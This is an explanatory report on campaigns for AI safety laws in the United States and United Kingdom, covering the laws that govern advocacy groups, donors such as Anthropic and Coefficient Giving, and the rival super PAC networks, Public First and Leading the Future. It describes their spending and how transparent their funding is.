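# Political advocacy for AI safety laws in the United States and United Kingdom: donors, campaign groups, tactics and evidence

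## The dispute over AI laws and the rules on political money

Since about 2023, nonprofits, donors and some AI company employees in the United States and the United Kingdom have campaigned for AI safety laws that would bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Bills usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Much of the industry opposes binding rules or wants far lighter ones. In the US, the two camps also disagree about whether only Congress should write the rules or the states should too.

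Election, tax and charity law in both countries shape how the campaign can spend its money. An American charity can brief a senator on AI but cannot tell people how to vote. That is allowed for a super PAC, a committee that exists to spend on elections, which can put millions of dollars into it but cannot give money to candidates. Many campaigns therefore run several legal entities.

### What the camps want

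Safety-aligned groups, which campaign for binding safety rules on advanced AI, differ widely in how much they ask for. The mildest demand is transparency. Transparency rules require developers to publish their safety precautions and report serious incidents to a public authority, but let them decide whether to release a model. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026, describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in roughly these terms. Liability rules would let victims or state lawyers sue a developer over harm its model caused, which gives the company a financial reason to be careful without a regulator having to specify the precautions. Licensing would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence,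 AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Some bills define it instead by its power to escape state control.

Most of the groups working on American legislation seek relatively mild measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for AI safeguards. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over serious harm. Secure AI Project helps state legislators with bills on safety plans and incident reporting. Public First Action pays for advertising on AI policy, and its affiliated super PACs back candidates of both parties who favour safeguards.

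The Future of Life Institute, best known for asking developers in a 2023 open letter to pause training the most powerful models, has since called for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, a London group, seeks a similar ban, largely by briefing parliamentarians. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests for an international halt to training the most powerful systems. A group that wants a ban can still support a reporting law as a first step, so these positions overlap more in practice than in the groups' slogans.

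The best-funded group making the opposing case is Leading the Future, a super PAC backed mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it aims to fight policies that hold back innovation, help China take the lead in AI or delay AI's benefits, and it wants a national approach to standards. The argument for a single standard is that a developer sells the same model in every state. If fifty legislatures each set their own definitions, thresholds and deadlines, the developer must either build to the strictest rules, which lets one state in effect legislate for the country, or withhold the model from some states. Compliance staff also cost a start-up a larger share of its budget than they cost Google, and a delay in California does not slow a laboratory in China. An early advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored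 the RAISE Act, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation."

The strength of the objections to AI laws depends on the bill. A law that applies only above high thresholds of computing power and revenue exempts most start-ups. The argument about competition with China is much stronger against licensing than against transparency rules, because waiting for a licence could take months, while publishing a safety plan takes a company little time.

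Congress can set a single national standard through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. "Floor" preemption sets a national minimum and allows stricter state laws, while "ceiling" preemption stops states from going further than the federal rule. Congress could also block state laws without replacing them, which is the prospect that most alarms safety-aligned groups. Public First Action, for instance, objects to federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards."

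The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether a federal standard is coming. In June 2026 Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, saw little energy going into writing one before the November midterm elections, Michigan Public reported. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which in practice means support from both parties. These obstacles support the advocates' claim that overriding state laws would leave no rules at all, at least for some time. The cost of complying with fifty different state regimes remains an argument on the other side.

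### What American organisations may do

Most American think tanks and research nonprofits are 501(c)(3) charities, named for the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. Donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the charity may not take part in election campaigns and may do only a limited amount of lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2024). Public charities can opt for a fixed test, under which the lobbying allowance starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend and is capped at $1 million a year. Lobbying here roughly means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation, so a charity can publish research or teach congressional staff how AI models work without using any of the allowance.

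The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation make lobbying its primary activity, provided that the legislation relates to its purpose. The group may also work for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity, though it may owe tax on that spending. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly. Both camps use 501(c)(4) groups. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists Public First Action on one side and Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to Leading the Future, on the other.

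The meaning of "primary" is not fully settled. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* gives the usual reading, that election work must stay under half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending. That limit is a convention and appears in neither the tax code nor the regulations. The Congressional Research Service has noted that how to measure campaign activity is also open to question. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* associates spending of 49 percent with groups that take an aggressive approach. A cautious group would stay well below that level.

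It is also not always clear what counts as "election work". An issue ad praises or criticises a politician on a policy without telling viewers how to vote. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer points out that such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes. The IRS considers circumstances such as whether the ad names a candidate, targets that candidate's voters and runs close to an election. A 501(c)(4) that is careful about wording and timing can therefore name a sympathetic politician in a television ad and still record the cost as education or lobbying.

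Super PACs, which exist to influence elections, may accept unlimited contributions, including from companies and unions, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers federal campaign finance law. They spend the money on independent expenditures, which are messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are produced without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the report may show only the nonprofit's name. Critics call this "dark money" because the people who funded the nonprofit are not disclosed.

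Donations directly to a candidate's campaign, or hard money, are much smaller, but the candidate decides how to spend them. From November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026, an individual could give each federal candidate $3,500 per election (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*). A primary and a general election count separately, so one supporter could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle. Companies may not give to federal candidates, but their employees may, and some staff of AI companies favour regulation and have money to give. States set their own limits for state races.

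Companies with federal government contracts, including AI companies, also may not make contributions in federal elections, and the FEC applies this ban to gifts to super PACs. When Transformer asked whether Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action complied with the ban, the company disclosed that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections.

Lobbying is disclosed separately, under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. An organisation whose own staff lobby the federal government must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying (the threshold since 2025). It must then report each quarter how much it spent, which issues it lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress or agencies it contacted. The reports do not name individual legislators, and they leave out most grassroots lobbying, in which a group gets members of the public to contact their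 own representatives.

### What British organisations may do

UK law restricts election spending far more than US law does. It treats an organisation that campaigns around elections without standing candidates as a non-party campaigner. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a statutory code of practice from the elections regulator, explains when such a group's spending falls under the rules. For a general election, the rules cover the 365 days up to polling day, even if nobody knew at the start that an election was coming. They apply to public-facing activity such as leaflets, rallies, canvassing and press events, but only if a reasonable person would regard it as intended to influence how people vote.

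Support for candidates who hold a particular policy can meet this "purpose test", so a leaflet asking people to vote for candidates who would ban superintelligence would probably count. A long-running campaign urging MPs to back a ban probably would not, because under the code, ongoing campaigns and campaigns with no call to vote a certain way are unlikely to qualify. Private briefings for MPs are not a regulated activity.

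An organisation based outside the UK may spend no more than £700 on regulated activity, which all but excludes American groups that have no British entity. A UK group must notify the Commission before it spends more than £10,000, and must report its spending and donations once it spends more than £20,000 in England or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* also caps a group's spending at a small percentage of what political parties may spend. The law firm Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non party campaigners* puts the cap for England at £586,548.60, and its figures for the four nations add up to £762,130. Under the act's formula, a group can spend only about £17,550 of this on any one constituency. Separate rules for local campaigns set a limit of £700 for a group that promotes a single named candidate.

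AI-linked groups, by comparison, spent more than $15 million on one congressional primary in New York in 2026. There is no British equivalent of the super PAC, and British groups have correspondingly more reason to work on politicians who already hold office. The parties and their candidates face limits as well: a party that contested every seat in Great Britain in 2024 could spend just over £46 million, candidates' spending included, by the reckoning of the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*

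Some of these rules may soon change. The Representation of the People Bill would raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. In July 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Tough new rules to crackdown on foreign money in UK elections* announced further measures, including one that would test company donations against five years of post-tax profits. The bill was not yet law in late November. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reported that the House of Lords was about to examine its political finance provisions, after the government tabled almost 300 amendments.

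Charities in England and Wales may campaign politically where this supports their charitable purpose and serves their best interests, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity campaigning in a general election period*. They may not support a political party. Their lobbying has no percentage cap, unlike in the US, but political activity cannot become a charity's sole continuing activity. Election law also applies to charities, though it rarely restricts their campaigning. Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non party campaigners* quotes the Electoral Commission's view that a charity obeying charity law will in most circumstances not meet the purpose test.

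The UK's lobbying rules are much looser. Its statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants for clients, and exempts those with turnover below the £90,000 threshold for VAT, the UK sales tax. Wingate reports in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's ethics watchdog, heard that the register captures just 4 to 6 percent of lobbying. Staff who lobby for their own employer need not register. According to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine ‘sunlight’ on UK Government lobbying*, this applies to charities and think tanks as well as companies, so neither Google's staff nor ControlAI's have to register. The watchdog has recommended a register of all lobbying activity, which would need a new act of Parliament.

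For now, the main public record of lobbying in the UK is the list of meetings with outside organisations that government departments publish for ministers and senior officials. It omits other contact, such as WhatsApp messages. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) used official data from Westminster and the Scottish Parliament and found that AI-related lobbying had grown elevenfold in three years, from 42 recorded engagements in 2022. This is good evidence of growing access, but it doesn't show what anyone spent. American filings disclose spending but don't name the legislators whom lobbyists met.

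| Vehicle | Lobbying | Election activity | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | None for or against candidates | Annual tax return, usually without donors' names; federal lobbying reports above the threshold |
| US 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Unlimited, if relevant to its purpose | Allowed if not the primary activity; by convention under half of spending | Annual tax return without donors' names; federal lobbying reports above the threshold; FEC reports on independent expenditures |
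| US super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent expenditures; no gifts to or coordination with candidates | Donors and spending, through the FEC; original donors may stay hidden behind a nonprofit |
| US federal candidate's campaign | Not its function | Unlimited spending, from individual gifts of up to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle | Donors above $200 and spending, through the FEC |
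| UK non-party campaigner | No cap | About £762,000 across the UK in the year before a general election, with lower constituency limits | Spending and donations above the reporting thresholds; meetings with ministers |
| UK charity | Allowed in support of its purpose, but not as its sole continuing activity | No support for parties or candidates; non-party rules apply if it meets the purpose test | Annual accounts; meetings with ministers |
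| UK consultant lobbyist | No cap | Non-party rules apply | Client names on the statutory register, if above the VAT threshold |

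## Who pays for the advocates, and how the money reaches a campaign

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few very rich donors, and most of it pays for research and training rather than politics. Charities cannot take part in elections, so the money for campaign advertising has to come through other channels. Its sources include AI company employees, trade unions and anonymous donors.

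### Foundations, wealthy donors and unions

By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for 2025 total about $400 million, and on a rough estimate it will give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, directed a little over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave roughly $30 million and plans to give $100 million in 2026.

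Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Several of his stated priorities would need legislation, including liability laws, labelling requirements and limits on the speed of AI development. The Future of Life Institute has its own endowment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

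These sums include money for technical research, university programmes and training courses, so they greatly overstate what advocates can spend on legislation. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gives through another.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with an affiliated 501(c)(4), draws on different donors. The Democratic organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with about $5 million from tech employees, labour unions and parents, according to *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (The Next Web, 2026). They hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections. By mid-October they had raised $11.7 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The group has used some of the money to attack candidates whom Leading the Future supports. It spent $1.2 million on its first general-election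 advertising, which targeted two Republicans and a Democrat, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

### From a donor to an advertisement

Public First Action moves more election money than any other safety-aligned group. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties.

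If a donor gives $100,000 to Public First Action, it can pass the money to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy. The super PAC can then advertise for a Democrat such as Colin Allred, a House candidate in Texas, whom it supported with about $400,000. Viewers see the super PAC's name on the ad. The FEC's records list Public First Action among the super PAC's donors but don't name the original donor.

An ad may not reveal the motive behind it either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. Many ads from both AI networks did not mention AI, including Jobs and Democracy's ad for Allred and Defending Our Values' ad for Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican. These two super PACs also took opposite positions on President Trump, depending on which voters they wanted to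 reach.

Donors who give under their own names rather than through the nonprofit have mostly chosen Public First PAC. It had raised $4.91 million by September 30, 2026 and bought no election ads of its own, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nearly all its spending was transfers to the two partisan super PACs. Anthropic employees gave about $3.15 million of the money it raised, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May.

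Four other Anthropic employees gave a total of about $2.15 million between June 8 and June 11, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a database of political spending. The next day, June 12, Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on Alex Bores in the New York primary. The filing that named these donors, and Amodei, came out in mid-July, about three weeks after the vote. Voters may therefore not learn about even a named donor's gift until after the election.

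| Super PAC | Party it supports | Raised by September 30, 2026 | From Public First Action | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | Both | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | Anthropic employees, $3.15 million; Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher, $500,000; a Google DeepMind employee, $250,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | Public First PAC, $4.05 million |
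| Defending Our Values | Republicans | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | Public First PAC, $300,000 |

The figures in the table come from Transformer's tracker and its page on the Republican committee, *Defending Our Values PAC*. Based on both sources, Public First Action contributed about $24.3 million, roughly four-fifths of the money that the three super PACs received from outside the network.

### Anthropic's two restricted gifts

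Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the only donor to Public First Action whose gifts are publicly known. It has given $40 million in two equal gifts. When it announced the first gift on February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards and that Public First Action was filling a gap. Anthropic described the group's work as public education and the promotion of safeguards, and did not mention any limit on election spending.

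Journalists understandably took the gift as election money. Bloomberg Government titled its report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described the recipient as a super PAC. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action publicly corrected such reports for two months, until a question from Transformer about the contractor ban brought the restriction to light in April. A spokesperson then described the gift as "exclusively in support of" the group's work on public education and responsible AI.

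When Anthropic announced the second gift on July 21, it wrote that Public First Action may not use either donation to sway federal, state or local elections. The group can still spend the money on lobbying, polling and issue ads. In July the group announced a large project of this general kind, a $15 million effort to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

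The gift could affect elections even though it could not pay for them. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to guess how much each side will spend in the next campaign from how much money it appears to have. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First Action look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future. Anthropic was growing so fast that people assumed it could give many millions more. Politicians could therefore support stricter rules with less fear of losing their seats, and other donors had a reason to take the group seriously.

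If Anthropic's restricted money pays for staff, research and issue ads, Public First Action can save its unrestricted donations for super PACs. The gifts may even raise the amount the group can safely spend on elections, which is customarily limited to half its total spending. Once it has spent Anthropic's $40 million on education and lobbying, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections without exceeding that limit.

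Transformer's conclusion in April that Public First Action might be a "paper tiger" now looks too harsh. At the time, the group's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending, and Carson's claims about its funds were hard to check. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported his claim that the nonprofit held more than $50 million in cash. Between April and June, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. None of this money could lawfully or contractually have come from Anthropic, so the group evidently had other large donors.

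It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's name attracted those donors. At the end of June, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given nothing since February, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. The timing fits their explanation, since the ten days included the New York primary. However, the $80 million is the group's own figure, and no public filing confirms it.

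### What employees give to candidates

AI company employees also give money directly to candidates, known as "hard money". Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports an analysis of FEC data showing that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies there were about 70 of them. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum per candidate per election. The three biggest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, which they could do only by supporting many candidates.

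About a third of the total went to two state legislators running for Congress. Bores received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's AI transparency law, received more than $110,000. OpenAI employees gave less, a little over $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. The totals are approximate because one person who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic still appeared in the filings as an OpenAI employee, and the FEC does not itemise donors who give a campaign less than $200.

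These sums are small beside a super PAC's budget, but a campaign can usually do more with each dollar. The candidate can use it to hire staff, organise volunteers or hold rallies, and can decide which message to advertise. A super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs, because the two are not allowed to coordinate, and must also pay its own staff. Federal law also entitles candidates to a television station's lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay the market price.

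Outside support can also hurt a candidate. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that a super PAC's mistakes can hurt a candidate who has no control over them. Bores's opponents used the support he received from Public First Action's network to portray him as beholden to billionaires. In Steinhauser's experience, candidates want a fully funded campaign first and super PAC support second.

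That is a practitioner's judgement, and it does not establish a fixed exchange rate between hard money and super PAC money. Contribution limits also make hard money more difficult to raise in large amounts. One employee can give Public First PAC $1 million, but a campaign would need more than 140 people to give the maximum for both the primary and the general election to raise as much.

Anthropic's corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, lets employees pool their donations. Unlike a super PAC, it may contribute directly to candidates. The company announced it in April, and by late May the PAC had raised $119,019 from employees but had not yet chosen any candidates. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens and decide for themselves how to participate in politics.

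### Undisclosed donors

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet most of its super PACs' money comes from donors it will not name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this criticism in April, when the undisclosed election money came to at least $5.5 million. By the end of September, that amount had more than quadrupled. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC. The donors to its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, are not public, but that group is not the main channel for its election spending.

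In Colorado, Public First Action spent less directly, giving $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that aims to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel, a House candidate who had sponsored AI legislation, and another $1 million against Rutinel's primary opponent. The ads dealt with immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Voters could not learn where the $2 million came from until after Rutinel had won, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

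The arrangement was legal, but Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on money in politics, compared it with "pop-up" super PACs, which groups create shortly before an election so that their donors stay hidden until afterwards. Transformer had described the tactic to her without naming the groups. Public First Action confirmed the gift but said that it "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund chose which ads to run. That explains who controlled the spending, but voters still did not know that an AI policy group had supplied the money.

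The group's policy is not to comment on its donors, but Carson told CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 under their own name, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common among groups of all kinds in American politics.

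Advocates can also argue that the two sorts of transparency have different purposes. Rules for AI developers help the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while donor disclosure helps voters detect corruption and judge who is trying to persuade them. Some donors also have an obvious reason for privacy. An OpenAI employee, for example, might not want to be seen opposing a super PAC that the company's president finances. But employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given to Public First PAC under their own names, so this reason cannot justify secrecy for every donor. The criticism is strong because a group that asks companies to accept outside scrutiny has made its own election funding harder to examine than its main opponent's.

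### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics also object that an AI company is paying to influence the rules for AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies, executives and investors behind more than $180 million in political donations before the midterms. The center argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary citizens, whichever policies a company favours. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) likewise treats Public First and Leading the Future as rival networks within one industry lobby.

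Some critics overstate Anthropic's role in funding the super PAC network. Citation Needed, for example, describes the company as the network's main funder. But Anthropic's own money cannot go to the super PACs, and gifts its employees made under their own names account for only about a tenth of what the three committees received from outside the network. The employees' true share may be higher, because some could also be among Public First Action's undisclosed donors.

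Anthropic answers that the policies it supports would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In the February notice, it also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers and argued that transparency rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models. By July it was also calling for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

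The usual theory of regulatory capture, in which a large company supports expensive rules because small competitors cannot afford to comply, does not fit a law that exempts small developers. A power to block releases could also cost Anthropic a great deal. Other policies it supports fit its commercial interests better. Stricter export controls on chips would hold back Chinese competitors, as would action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Testing and security requirements would cost less for a company that already does such work than for a large rival that does not. These policies could be profitable for Anthropic and still be in the public interest.

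The blogger thezvi offers a different defence in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, pointing out that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage employees from speaking publicly about the risk of human extinction. A company that used those fears as marketing would presumably encourage such talk, and its most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. This is decent evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's lobbying, because a company with sincere staff can still prefer rules that suit it.

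### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Opponents of AI regulation often portray the advocates as the movement's political arm. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned in the Los Angeles Times against "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Glasspool Malone and Malone go further in *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, a fiercely partisan newsletter, and describe a small network that defined the danger, funded the research on it and now proposes the solutions.

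Coefficient Giving grew out of the effective altruism movement, and Curi notes its close ties to AI executives, particularly at Anthropic. Most of the named individual donors to Public First Action's super PACs in April had links to effective altruism or to the AI safety community around San Francisco. Employees of Coefficient Giving and of research groups in the same community have also given hard money to Bores and Wiener. Coefficient Giving is the main donor to Transformer, which uncovered much of this, though Transformer has still published stories that embarrassed Public First Action.

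Some donors are open about the connection and give a more ordinary political motive. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted the decision to give. Eliosoff did not want a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry's money had an outsized influence on candidates' positions. If a rich and ruthless group can frighten politicians into silence, Eliosoff said, "that motivates me to step in."

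Carson replies that concern about AI extends well beyond any one movement. Carson told CNBC that "everybody from the right to the left" recognises that powerful models are dangerous as well as useful. Polls also show broad concern. In one that Anthropic cited, 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But people who want regulation may be thinking of jobs or children's safety rather than effective altruists' priorities. Guardrails Alliance, which has union funding and an interest in workers' rights, is closer to those concerns.

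The criticism is most persuasive as a warning about concentrated funding. When one funder gives more than six times as much as the next largest, its mistaken assumptions can spread to many of the groups that depend on it, and a change in its priorities can leave them all short of money at once. New donors who work at AI companies reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving, but many of them come from the same community, and their ability to give depends on the success of the companies they want regulated.

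## How the advocates' resources compare with industry's

The AI industry has far more money than the groups that want to regulate it, but its advantage varies by political activity. Large technology companies dominate lobbying in Washington and meetings with British ministers. In the 2026 American elections the gap was much smaller, and by one measure the advocates spent more. The election figures are easy to misread because some are pledges, some are donations received and others are spending.

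### Industry's election committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million for national and state candidates of both parties (Fortune, 2025). It was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Fairshake built up a very large fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict crypto rules and reward friendly ones in both parties.

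A handful of people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the group's first filing with the FEC, lists $50.1 million in contributions through 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026.

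The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It buys no election ads itself. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres in October 2026. Half of the network's federal election spending supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores.

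In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and promoted them through its nonprofit, Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker of political spending. Because the promotion consisted of issue ads, no filing shows what it cost.

The super PACs' filings may also disclose less than they should. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports on a complaint to the FEC in which the Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If the complaint is right, the public can see how much the committees spent but not who ultimately received it.

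Meta has built a separate operation for elections in the states, where many AI laws originate, and names four committees on its website. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). TechStory dates the $45 million transfer to late September 2025. The other two committees are Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats.

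Most of this money was still unspent when the main primaries ended. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* found that Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by June 22, all in Texas and Illinois, and described the two largest committees as dormant. These committees work on state races, so totals of federal election spending leave them out.

### Money promised, received and counted twice

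Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by April 2026. Named donors had given its super PACs only about $76 million by mid-October. Part of the difference is donations to Build American AI, which the FEC filings do not cover. Much of the rest is probably promised donations.

The figures for the end of 2025 suggest this. NOTUS reported that the network said it had $70 million in cash. Filings from its three super PACs show about $50 million of this, which leaves about $20 million for the nonprofit. But if the network had received $125 million, it must have spent $55 million in under five months, and the super PACs spent little more than $1 million of that.

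The total more likely included money the donors had yet to pay. The second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz arrived in February. Brockman had also planned to give a second $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. These two sums would cover most of the unexplained $55 million. This explanation is an inference from the dates and amounts, but the Bloomberg report describes the $140 million as "committed", whereas Axios had reported it as raised.

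Transfers between committees can also cause money to be counted twice. Think Big reported raising $5.5 million in 2025, but $5 million of this came from Leading the Future, which had already reported it as a donation from someone else. Citation Needed's November page on the network adds up the committees' receipts to get $80.8 million. Its July page, *Networks*, gives $75.8 million, which matches the donations from outside the network.

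Spending totals can go wrong in the same way. By October 14, Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, which cites FEC data. Adding the $52.16 million to the $37.3 million that its affiliates spent on federal races gives almost $90 million, but counts most of the affiliates' spending twice.

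The three super PACs linked to Public First Action had raised just under $30 million by the end of September, after the same correction for the $4.35 million that one of them passed to the other two. Leading the Future's super PACs had raised about two and a half times as much. With Meta's $65 million added, industry's total was nearly five times the advocates'.

Broader counts can give much larger totals. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, reported that 17 committees had raised more than $237 million by June 12. Two months later, Citation Needed's tracker counted $107 million raised by AI-focused committees, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The gap comes mainly from which committees each count included, since both put spending at about $55 million.

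### What each side spent on the elections

The Bloomberg report gives the broadest totals for the two networks after the November vote. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First's network spent more than $63 million by its own count. On these numbers, the advocates outspent their main opponent by about a sixth, but the two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending.

Federal filings show much less than $63 million in spending by Public First. Its super PACs had reported $23.3 million in independent expenditures by October 22, according to Citation Needed, and were unlikely to spend most of the remaining $40 million in the final two weeks. Some of the difference went to other super PACs. Besides the $2 million for Latino Victory Fund, Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, which opposed a House candidate in San Francisco. Issue ads probably account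 for much of the rest, so the $63 million may include advertising that Anthropic's restricted gifts could legally pay for.

Leading the Future also spent money beyond its $37.3 million in federal independent expenditures, including over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. It appears to have spent more than Public First on openly electoral ads in federal races, but Public First may have spent more once issue ads and gifts to other groups are included.

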